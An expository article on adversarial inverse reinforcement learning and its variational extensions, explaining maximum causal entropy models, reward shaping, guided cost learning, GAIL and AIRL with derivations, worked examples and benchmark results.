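# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and its variational extensions

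## Background: inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent was pursuing from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies the reward, a numerical score for each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method from 2017, infers the reward by training two learners. A classifier containing the reward learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an imitator's, and the imitator learns to score well under that reward. Variational extensions add learned probability distributions, for example over which of several goals the expert was pursuing.

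Inferring a reward from demonstrations is useful in practice because people can often perform a task they would struggle to score. Even pushing a peg into a hole needs a non-trivial reward function if the robot works from camera images (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Economists came to the same problem separately, for example when they tried to infer what workers value from the job offers they take. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the economists' standard model and the one behind AIRL make identical predictions about behaviour.

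### The decision process

The setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, a distribution over starting states, a transition distribution T(s'|s,a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition distribution also goes by the name of the environment's dynamics. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), whose probability is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

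p(τ) = p(s₀) · Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ). With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is weighted by about 0.37. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

One more quantity does a lot of work later. The occupancy of a policy records how often it visits each state and action, with later visits discounted:

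d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to one, so occupancy is a probability distribution. Expected return is the average reward under this distribution, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore have the same expected return under every possible reward. This means a learner that matches the expert's occupancy also matches the expert's performance, without needing to know the expert's reward.

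### Two ambiguities

In the inverse problem, the learner is not given the reward and must find one that explains a set of demonstrations, which are trajectories recorded from an expert with policy π_E. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), characterised the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The problem is underdetermined because this set contains more than one reward.

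Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), who introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ambiguities. Many policies can explain the same finite set of demonstrations, and many rewards can explain the same policy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere explains any policy, including the expert's, because every policy is optimal under it.

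An older approach matches features. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ might count miles of motorway or sharp left turns and θ holds the unknown weights. A learner whose expected discounted feature totals equal the expert's then has the same expected return as the expert, whatever θ is. But *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) objects that many different policies produce the same totals, and feature matching alone gives no reason to pick one.

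### The maximum causal entropy model

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" picks the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among all those that match the expert's expected features, because this adds the fewest assumptions beyond the match itself. In a deterministic environment, a path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal rewards are equally likely and paths with higher rewards are exponentially more likely.

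When transitions are random, simply multiplying the path formula by the transition probabilities can give wrong predictions. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can take a long safe route to a goal, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The multiplied formula treats reaching the goal by the shortcut as an outcome the agent can choose in exchange for log 2, or about 0.69, less reward. With enough discounting, the model then predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the safe route always has the higher expected return.

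Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, each conditioned on what the agent could know at the time. Causal entropy is the expected sum of −γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) along a trajectory. An equivalent way to put the model is that the expert maximises return plus this entropy. The solution has a recursive form:

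Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here Q is the value of taking an action and V is the value of being in a state. Both are "soft" versions of the usual quantities because the log of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum over actions. The policy, called soft-optimal, is proportional to exp(Q). The difference Q − V is the advantage, which measures how much better an action's value is than the state's value. In this model, the optimal policy's advantage is exactly log π(a|s), an identity AIRL relies on heavily.

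A small example from the 2008 paper shows the effect of the soft value. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. Two share their first road and then fork, while the third is separate from the start. A model that compares only the best route starting on each first road gives each road a probability of 50%, so the two forking routes get 25% each. Because two good routes continue from the fork, its soft value is log 2 higher than that of a single route. This makes the shared road twice as likely as the other road, so each route gets a probability of one third.

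The entropy term also gives every demonstrated action a nonzero probability. Gleave and Toyer consider this a main attraction of the model, since people often act suboptimally and their lapses can be modeled as random mistakes. But the model assumes that the expert makes errors less often when they lose more reward. A consistent bias doesn't look random, so it will be mistaken for a preference.

### What is left of the second ambiguity

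The entropy model resolves the first ambiguity because each reward now implies a single policy. It also rules out the all-zero reward, which predicts uniformly random behaviour and so no longer fits an expert who acts with purpose. However, more than one reward can still explain the same demonstrations.

Engineers often add bonus rewards to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping, but the bonuses can backfire. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal worth 100. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a forward step gains 2 points and a backward step still loses only 1, so the bicycle can gain a point per round trip indefinitely by moving back and forth. Something similar had happened in a real experiment, where an agent learned to ride in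 circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward. The theorem is that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Conversely, without further assumptions about the decision process, any other added term can make the learned policy suboptimal. (Multiplying the reward by a positive constant is harmless too, for an agent that simply maximises return.) In the bicycle's case a potential that rises by 3 per state gives the same bonus going forward but takes it back on the return, so a round trip costs 2 points, exactly as before.

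The proof starts by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal Q, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s') inside the expectation. This gives the same equation for the shaped reward, with Q(s,a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the ranking of actions doesn't change. Gleave and Toyer extend the argument to the soft case, where shaping leaves the advantage, and therefore every action probability, unchanged.

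Kang, drawing on a 2002 econometric result by Magnac and Thesmar, states that with the dynamics and discount fixed, two rewards give the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term, averaged over next states. More demonstrations cannot resolve this ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, because even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy does not determine Φ. Determining it requires an outside restriction. Econometricians usually assume that the reward of one action in each state is known, whereas AIRL restricts the form of the reward.

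### Fitting the reward, and the constant that gets in the way

Given the model, fitting a reward is maximum likelihood: choose the parameters θ that make the demonstrations most probable. The algebra is easiest when transitions are deterministic and trajectories start from one state. Write R_θ(τ) for the discounted return of τ under the current reward. Then

p_θ(τ) = exp(R_θ(τ)) / Z_θ

where the normalising constant Z_θ is the sum of exp(R_θ) over every trajectory the environment allows. Taking logs gives R_θ(τ) − log Z_θ. The gradient of log Z_θ turns out to be the average gradient of the return under the model's own distribution, so the gradient of the expected log-likelihood is

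E_expert[∇R_θ(τ)] − E_model[∇R_θ(τ)]

For a reward linear in features, the gradient is the expert's expected feature totals minus the model's. If the expert drives more motorway miles than the current model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. Learning stops when the totals agree. Gleave and Toyer show that the same gradient holds when transitions are random, with the model's expected totals computed under the soft-optimal policy. They add that the feature-matching justification no longer applies when the reward is a neural network, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

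The first average is easy to estimate from the demonstrations. The second is hard because it requires Z_θ or something equivalent. With four actions and fifty steps there are about 10³⁰ action sequences, too many to list. When the transition probabilities are available, the recursion for Q and V makes listing the sequences unnecessary, and in the deterministic case log Z_θ is the soft value of the starting state. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues studied a deterministic case, modelling Pittsburgh taxi drivers on a road map with more than 300,000 segments, where every turn has a predictable result. Even so, to save time, they compared each demonstrated route only with a smaller class of reasonably good ones.

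A walking robot has no such map. Its states are continuous and its dynamics are unknown, so the learner can try actions and observe the results but cannot run the recursion. Computing Z_θ then amounts to solving a full entropy-regularised reinforcement learning problem, which must be solved again every time θ changes.

Sampling offers a way round. Draw trajectories from some other distribution q and use the identity

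Z_θ = E_q[exp(R_θ(τ)) / q(τ)]

This is correct for any q that covers all possible trajectories, but it is useful only if q often produces the ones with high reward. If q moves a robot at random, the robot almost never walks, so a few lucky samples would dominate the estimate. The ideal q is the soft-optimal policy, which the learner doesn't have. The learner therefore trains q alongside the reward, alternating between a few steps of reinforcement learning to bring q closer to the current optimum and one update to the reward using samples from q.

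Generative adversarial training, first developed to produce realistic data such as images, has the same alternating structure. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator D(x) estimates the probability that a sample x came from the real data. The discriminator learns to maximise E_data[log D(x)] + E_generator[log(1 − D(x))], while the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. For a fixed generator, the optimal discriminator is D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_generator(x)), and its log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), equal log p_data(x) − log p_generator(x). A well-trained discriminator therefore estimates the ratio of the two densities without requiring a formula for either. When the generator matches the data, the optimal D is ½ everywhere. In AIRL, the policy is the generator and the discriminator contains the reward.

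### Hidden contexts and variational bounds

So far, we have assumed one expert with one reward. Real collections of demonstrations often mix several tasks or preferences, and the demonstrations may not be labeled by task or preference. The usual approach is to assume that each trajectory depends on an unobserved variable m, called the latent context, with a prior distribution p(m). Learning from a trajectory would ideally use the posterior p(m|τ), but computing it requires summing or integrating over every possible context, which is often infeasible. Variational inference trains an encoder network q(m|τ) to approximate the posterior.

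The training objective is the evidence lower bound:

log p(τ) ≥ E_q[log p(τ|m)] − KL(q(m|τ) ‖ p(m))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q − log p under q. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The first term on the right is the reconstruction term, which is high when contexts drawn from the encoder make the observed trajectory likely. The second term penalizes the encoder for departing from the prior. The gap between the two sides is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, so raising the bound improves the approximation.

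Suppose a taxi is heading either for the airport or for the station, with equal prior probability. Airport trips turn left at the first junction 80% of the time and station trips 20%. If the taxi turns left, the true posterior puts 80% on the airport. The overall probability of a left turn is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. An encoder that outputs the true posterior has a reconstruction term of −0.50 and a divergence of 0.19. Subtracting the divergence gives −0.69, so the bound is tight. An encoder that stays at 50–50 regardless of the turn has no divergence but a worse reconstruction term, for a total of −0.92. An encoder that puts 100% on the airport has the best reconstruction term, −0.22, but its divergence is 0.69, so its total is also −0.92.

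The encoder that stays at 50–50 has learned nothing about the context. This can be measured with mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another on average. For variables X and Y, it is the average of log p(x|y) − log p(x). In the taxi example, the turn carries 0.19 nats of information about the destination, out of a possible 0.69. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair et al., 2019) reviews ways to bound mutual information when it can't be computed exactly, and two of these bounds recur in work on adversarial rewards.

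The upper bound applies when Y is a noisy encoding of X whose distribution p(y|x) the designer controls. Pick any fixed distribution q(y) and

I(X;Y) ≤ E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ q(y))]

This is the same divergence that appears in the evidence lower bound, averaged over the data. Penalising it puts a ceiling on how much an encoding can carry about its input. The lower bound works in the opposite direction. For a context m and the trajectories it gives rise to,

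I(m;τ) ≥ E[log q(m|τ)] + H(m)

where H(m) is the entropy of the context and q is any guess at the posterior. Maximising it rewards behaviour from which an observer could recover the context. In general the entropy term is unknown, which makes the bound hard to evaluate, but here the designer chose the prior and can calculate it. Poole and colleagues warn that existing lower bounds of this family become badly biased or noisy when the true information is large. A context with only a few possible values is in less danger, since the information can never exceed the logarithm of their number.

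## How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning works (2016–2017)

AIRL builds on guided cost learning, a robotics method that estimates the normalising constant Z_θ from the trajectories of a policy still in training. Later in 2016, some of the same researchers proved that guided cost learning is a GAN with an unusual discriminator. AIRL applies this kind of discriminator to single steps instead of whole trajectories.

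### Guided cost learning

Earlier methods for estimating Z_θ by sampling fixed the distribution q in advance, either as a uniform distribution or as something close to the demonstrations. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, improved q during training instead. The paper works with costs, which are negative rewards. Written with rewards, its loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ_demonstrations R_θ(τᵢ) + log[(1/M) Σ_samples exp(R_θ(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)]

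The first term falls as the demonstrations' reward rises, and the second is the sampled estimate of log Z_θ. The gradient weights each sample in proportion to exp(R_θ)/q, so a trajectory gets extra weight if it has a high reward under the current R_θ but q rarely produces it. This weighting corrects for q not yet being the soft-optimal policy.

In each round, the robot runs its current controller and adds the new trajectories to a store of all earlier ones. The algorithm updates the reward by taking gradient steps on random batches from this store. It then updates the controller with one step towards higher reward plus entropy, limiting how much the controller can change. Since the stored trajectories come from many past controllers, the importance weights use the average density of all those controllers.

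When batches are small, the sample set must also include the demonstrations. Otherwise the network can keep raising the reward of the demonstrations without changing the reward of the samples, and the loss falls without limit. Finn and colleagues report that this happened frequently. Since the density that a person's demonstrations are drawn from is unknown, they approximated it with a Gaussian.

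The experiments tested guided cost learning on a PR2 robot, with 25 to 30 demonstrations per task that people gave by moving the robot's arm. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack. A hand-written cost had made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded every time, while an earlier method with a fixed q never did. The other task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate by camera. The policy trained alongside the reward succeeded 84.7% of the time, but a new policy trained on the finished reward succeeded only 34% of the time.

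According to the paper, this happens because the learned costs for complex skills fit the demonstrations only locally. In such cases, it recommends keeping the policy and discarding the cost. That works for imitation, but it is an awkward result for a method meant to infer rewards.

### The same algorithm as a GAN

An image generator usually cannot report its own density q, so an ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio between q and the density p of the real data. A policy can report the probability of every action it takes. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, therefore filled in the known q and left only the expert's density to learn, in the form the maximum entropy model gives it:

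D_θ(τ) = [exp(R_θ(τ))/Z] / [exp(R_θ(τ))/Z + q(τ)]

The discriminator is still an ordinary binary classifier, with log-odds R_θ(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). The only changes are to subtract log q(τ) from the input to the final sigmoid and to interpret the trainable bias as −log Z. When transitions are random, their probabilities appear in both densities and cancel in the log-odds.

The proof that this GAN is guided cost learning has three parts. Let μ be an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples, and let μ̃ = ½ exp(R_θ)/Z + ½ q be the model's estimate of the mixture's density.

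The first part concerns Z. Setting the derivative of the discriminator's loss with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = E_μ[exp(R_θ(τ)) / μ̃(τ)]

This is the importance-sampling estimate of the normalising constant, with the demonstrations in the sample set as before. Second, at this value of Z, the derivative of the loss with respect to θ equals the derivative of guided cost learning's loss, as long as the importance weights count as constants. The last part concerns the generator, which minimises the average of log(1 − D) − log D. Substituting the formula for D turns this into

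log Z − E_q[R_θ(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)]

The discriminator's Z is fixed while the generator trains, so minimising this expression maximises expected reward plus entropy, which is also the controller's objective in guided cost learning.

The special discriminator is optimal when exp(R_θ)/Z equals p, a condition that does not depend on q. So the generator can change without changing the reward that the discriminator should learn. Finn and colleagues suggested that this might make training considerably more stable.

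A policy with a known density could also learn by behavioural cloning, which maximises the probability of the expert's actions in the demonstrated states. But when a cloned policy makes a small mistake, it reaches states slightly different from the demonstrated ones, where it is more likely to make another. These errors compound and take the agent far from the demonstrated states. Adversarial training avoids some of this because the policy acts in the environment during training and is penalised for reaching states the expert doesn't visit.

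The equivalence paper is purely theoretical. Fu and colleagues ran what they believe was the first empirical test of the trajectory method, which they called GAN-GCL.

### Imitation without a recoverable reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) had already used a discriminator on single state–action pairs. Its method, GAIL, came from asking which policy results from inferring a reward and then training on it, if the reward may be any function of state and action. With no penalty on the choice of reward, the resulting policy's occupancy exactly equals the expert's. Inverse reinforcement learning then amounts to a constrained optimisation problem, in which the reward values are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match at every state and action.

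Exact matching is a bad idea with a limited number of demonstrations, because the policy could never visit a state–action pair that the demonstrations happened to miss. Ho and Ermon therefore replaced the exact constraint with a penalty that grows with the mismatch. Their choice of penalty leads to

min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

where H is causal entropy and λ sets its weight. (Their paper labels policy samples as 1 and expert samples as 0, so D and 1 − D trade places in their formulas.) With an optimal discriminator, the first two terms equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, up to a constant. This divergence adds up the KL divergences from each distribution to their average, and is zero only when they match. The policy's reward for a step is −log(1 − D).

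On the harder of nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. On Reacher, a simple arm task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL's weakness was that it needed roughly as much practice as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

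However, GAIL does not produce a usable reward. Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every action in every state, so the reward −log(1 − D) is always 0.69. An agent trained from scratch on this constant reward would learn nothing about the task. Stopping earlier doesn't give a usable reward either, because the discriminator's output then depends on how the current policy differs from the expert.

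### AIRL's discriminator and training loop

Fu and colleagues kept GAIL's single steps and put the known policy probability back into the discriminator:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)]

Here f is a learned score. This discriminator also outputs 0.5 everywhere once training succeeds, but now that output requires exp(f) to equal π, so f still holds information about the expert after D has become flat. The training loop is short:

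1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train D by logistic regression to separate steps in the demonstrations from steps in the policy's trajectories. Only f is trainable at this stage.
3. Give each of the policy's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. Update the policy on these rewards with any reinforcement learning algorithm, then go back to step 1.

For the continuous control tasks, Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Most tasks used 10,000 steps of experience per update. For step 2, they mixed in policy samples from the previous 20 iterations. Without old samples, the reward function can lose the signal that trained an earlier policy, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch. Mixing them in partly addresses the problem guided cost learning had on the pouring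 task, where the learned cost was only locally valid.

### What the two updates optimise

The policy's reward simplifies once the formula for D goes in. The two logarithms are

log D = f − log(exp(f) + π)

log(1 − D) = log π − log(exp(f) + π)

Their difference is f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Summed over a trajectory, the first part is the return under f and the second is the entropy bonus. The policy is therefore doing ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, with f as the reward. (The background section of the AIRL paper prints the trajectory version with the opposite sign, log(1 − D) − log D, which would reward a policy for being easy to tell from the expert. The paper's algorithm and appendix have it right.)

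This reward is the sum of two standard GAN objectives, log D and −log(1 − D). The first is always negative and the second, which GAIL uses, is always positive. The sign matters when an episode ends as soon as the robot falls over. Gleave and Toyer cite the finding that a fixed positive reward per step is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, because the robot collects more reward the longer it stays upright. An always-positive reward can therefore make an imitation method look better than it is. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but Gleave and Toyer still recommend comparing algorithms on fixed-length episodes.

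For the discriminator, the derivative of log D is (1 − D)∇f and the derivative of log(1 − D) is −D∇f. Its objective therefore has the gradient

E_expert[(1 − D)∇f] − E_π[D∇f]

The expert's steps push f up and the policy's steps push it down, while steps that the discriminator already classifies confidently and correctly have little effect. This update resembles the likelihood gradient for a reward, which is the average of ∇R_θ under the expert minus its average under the model. The two differ because the discriminator's update weights steps by (1 − D) and D, which vary from step to step, and because its second average is over the current policy instead of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward.

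Both obstacles disappear under a strong assumption. Fu and colleagues assume that the policy has already reached the optimum of its own objective for the current f. Gleave and Toyer spell out what else this needs: f must already be the soft-optimal advantage for some reward, and π the policy that goes with it. Then exp(f) = π, so D is 0.5 at every step, and the gradient becomes

½(E_expert[∇f] − E_π[∇f])

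which is half the likelihood gradient. Their version of the result also requires deterministic transitions and no discounting, although people routinely run AIRL with a discount.

In practice, the policy takes only one or a few steps between discriminator updates, and nothing keeps f equal to an advantage during training. The likelihood argument is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how well the policy keeps up with the discriminator. Gleave and Toyer regard the argument as intuition for why AIRL often works, and state that it does not show that training converges.

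### One state, two actions

Suppose there is a single state with two actions, A and B. The expert chooses A 80% of the time, and the policy initially chooses each action half the time. The best discriminator compares these frequencies, so it gives A a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62 of coming from the expert, and B a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29. Substituting these values for D in the formula and solving for exp(f) gives 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which are the expert's probabilities.

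The policy's reward for A is log(0.8/0.5) = +0.47, and for B it is log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, so the policy shifts towards A. If the discriminator is retrained to its optimum each time, the numbers change as follows.

| Policy (A / B) | D (A / B) | exp(f) (A / B) | Policy's reward (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.8 / 0.2 | +0.47 / −0.92 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.8 / 0.2 | +0.13 / −0.41 |
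| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.8 / 0.2 | −0.12 / +0.69 |

The policy's rewards fall to zero when it matches the expert, and they push it back towards the expert's behaviour if it overshoots. f stays at log 0.8 = −0.22 for A and log 0.2 = −1.61 for B. Someone could therefore discard the policy, train a new agent on f with the entropy bonus, and get the 80–20 split back. An agent that maximised f without the bonus would always choose A.

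With GAIL, the rewards at the start would be 0.96 for A and 0.34 for B, which also favours A. Once the policy matched the expert, both would be 0.69, so the preference for A could no longer be recovered from the discriminator.

### When the policy visits different states

The example is unusually kind to AIRL because the expert and the policy are always in the same state. With many states, the discriminator also picks up on where each of them spends its time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the optimal discriminator for state–action pairs in terms of occupancy:

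D*(s,a) = d_E(s,a) / [d_E(s,a) + d_π(s,a)]

They state this for GAIL, but AIRL's discriminator faces the same classification problem. If f is flexible enough to reach the optimum, the two expressions for D must be equal, which gives exp(f)/π(a|s) = d_E(s,a)/d_π(s,a). Each occupancy is the frequency of the state times the probability of the action, so π(a|s) cancels and leaves

exp(f(s,a)) = π_E(a|s) · d_E(s)/d_π(s)

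The score f is therefore log π_E(a|s) plus the log of the ratio of how often the expert visits the state to how often the policy does.

Suppose the expert spends 30% of its time in the state from the example, and the policy only 10%. The ratio is 3, so exp(f) is 2.4 for A and 0.6 for B, which are no longer probabilities. If the policy still chooses evenly between the actions, its rewards are log(2.4/0.5) = +1.57 for A and log(0.6/0.5) = +0.18 for B. Even B, which the expert seldom chooses, earns a positive reward, because being in this state at all makes the policy look more like the expert. If the policy spent 30% of its time there and the expert 10%, both rewards would be negative (−0.63 and −2.01).

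The extra term helps imitation because it draws the policy towards states the expert visits. But it makes f harder to interpret as a reward before training has finished, because it depends on the current policy and changes whenever the policy's visits change. A copy of f frozen halfway through training would keep giving extra reward for states that an earlier policy had visited too rarely.

The trajectory version avoids this problem because q(τ) accounts for everything the policy did to reach each state. AIRL's discriminator uses only π(a|s), since the policy's state frequencies have no formula when the dynamics are unknown. Working with single steps makes the target for f depend on the generator.

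When the policy matches the expert's actions and state visits, the ratio is 1 and f = log π_E(a|s). This is the expert's soft-optimal advantage, by the identity from the maximum causal entropy model. It is a valid reward in the original environment, but it scores each action according to what the expert would have done in that environment, so Fu and colleagues split f into a reward term g and a shaping term h.

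### Imitation benchmarks

Fu and colleagues first compared the methods on plain imitation. Each method received 50 demonstrations from an expert trained with TRPO on the true reward. AIRL used an unrestricted state–action reward, except in one variant whose reward depended only on the state. The scores are returns under the true reward, averaged over five runs.

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
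|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL (whole trajectories) | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | 988.4 (probably a misprint) |

AIRL and GAIL perform about equally well. GAIL scores 120 points higher on Ant, a four-legged robot, and AIRL scores 197 points higher on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner. The table does not give the spread between runs, so differences of this size may be noise. Ho and Ermon had argued that learning a reward first is an indirect and slow way to imitate. The result counts against that claim, because AIRL learned a reward with no visible loss in performance.

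The trajectory version fails on every task harder than Pendulum. On Swimmer it scores less than one point above the random policy, and on Ant its improvement over the random policy is about a third of the expert's. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator over whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor learning signal. This is plausible because 50 demonstrations give a trajectory classifier only 50 positive examples, whereas a single-step classifier can learn from every step in them.

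The random policy's score of 988.4 on Half-Cheetah is hard to believe. It would put an untrained policy above state-only AIRL and more than 1,600 points above GAN-GCL, yet the random policy scores lowest in the other three tasks. The score may be missing a minus sign, since −988.4 would make the random policy lowest here too. The comparison between AIRL and GAIL doesn't depend on this score.

These scores come from policies trained together with their rewards, in the same environment as the expert's demonstrations. Fu and colleagues compare this to testing on the training set. GAIL scores just as well without a recoverable reward, so a good score here is no evidence that AIRL's f would be useful to another agent.

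### The discriminator as a choice of moments

Economists have a different way to understand what the discriminator does. They often have models that are easy to simulate but have no usable formula for the likelihood. They commonly estimate these models with the simulated method of moments, which adjusts the model until certain averages in the simulated data, called moments, match those in the real data. For example, a model of retirement saving might have to reproduce average wealth at each age. Choosing the moments is difficult because an estimate based on too few can miss what is informative in the data, while one based on a great many behaves poorly in samples of realistic size.

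*An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation* (Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot, 2020) estimates the parameters of an economic model using a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the model's simulated data from real data. The estimate is the set of parameters that makes the classifier do worst. If the classifier is a logistic regression on the raw variables, the estimate is equivalent in large samples to matching the averages of those variables with optimal weights. If the classifier is the exact likelihood ratio, the result is maximum likelihood. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently rich neural network can approach the precision of maximum likelihood without a formula for the likelihood.

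In a test case with 300 real and 300 simulated observations, the theoretical standard deviation was 2.45, compared with 1.73 for maximum likelihood. It was higher because the randomness of the simulated sample doubles the variance when the two samples are the same size. Kaji and colleagues then applied the method to the savings of elderly Americans and found that the wish to leave a bequest matters at all levels of wealth.

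*Generative Predictive Distributions for Time Series* (2026) describes the discriminator as a test function that adapts to find the features that best separate real from simulated data. This connects AIRL with older feature-matching methods, in which a researcher picked the features in advance. In AIRL's discriminator gradient, ∇f takes the place of those features and changes as the network trains, so the policy and the expert can be compared on whatever still distinguishes them.

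Rawat and Rust further argue that the econometric results justify the way adversarial reward learning scales to large problems. That seems too strong. In the work of Kaji and colleagues, the quantities of interest are parameters of the generator, and the economist can discard the discriminator after estimation. In AIRL, the reward is inside the discriminator. The econometric theorems concern how precisely the method estimates the generator, so at most they support the claim that AIRL's policy will resemble the expert's, but they do not guarantee that f is the expert's reward.

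## Separating the reward from the environment's dynamics (2017 onward)

The advantage that AIRL recovers depends on where each action led in the original environment, so it can mislead a new agent if the environment changes. Fu and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator a separate term for a reward that does not depend on the dynamics.

### Why the advantage does not transfer

Suppose an agent starts in state S, which has a reward of 0, and makes one choice. Left leads to a goal state G with a reward of 1, and right leads to a dead end D with a reward of 0. The episode ends after G or D. With γ = 0.9 and no entropy bonus, the optimal values are V(G) = 1, V(D) = 0 and V(S) = 0.9.

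Shaping the reward with Φ equal to the optimal value gives left a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 and right a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Nothing follows G, so its reward becomes 1 − 1 = 0.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S, going left | 0 | 0 |
| S, going right | 0 | −0.9 |
| G | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward is the advantage. It pays 0.9 more for left, so an agent trained on either column goes left.

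Then someone swaps the exits, so that left leads to D and right leads to G. Under the true reward, right is now worth 0.9 and left is worth 0, so a new agent goes right. Under the shaped reward, left still returns 0 and right still returns −0.9, so the agent goes left into the dead end.

Shaping fails here only because the reward stores it as a fixed number for each action. If the term γΦ(s') were computed from the state the agent actually reaches, the reward after the swap would be −0.9 for left and 0 for right, and the agent would go right. But a reward network that takes only the state and action as inputs doesn't receive the next state, so each action keeps the value of the state it led to before the swap.

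### Splitting the score

Fu and colleagues gave the discriminator the next state as an extra input and wrote its score as

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here g is the reward term and h is the shaping term. The rest of the discriminator and the training loop stay the same. In the exit example, setting g to the true reward and h to the optimal values makes f equal the advantage, which is 0 for left and −0.9 for right. A new agent can then train on g alone.

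The paper calls a reward r' disentangled from a set of dynamics if r' and the true reward r have the same optimal policy under every transition distribution in the set. The true reward in the exit example trivially meets this definition, but the shaped state–action reward fails it after a single swap.

Writing f in this form does not guarantee the right split. Suppose g may depend on the action as well as the state. Kang shows that in a deterministic environment any h at all will then do, because

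g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s') + h(s)

always makes f equal the advantage. With h = 0, the whole advantage ends up in g. Restricting g to the state removes most of this freedom, but whether it removes all of it depends on the environment.

### When the split is unique

Fu and colleagues require the environment's dynamics to be decomposable. Two states are linked if some state can reach either of them in one step, perhaps by different actions. If X is linked to Y and Y to Z, then X is also linked to Z. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

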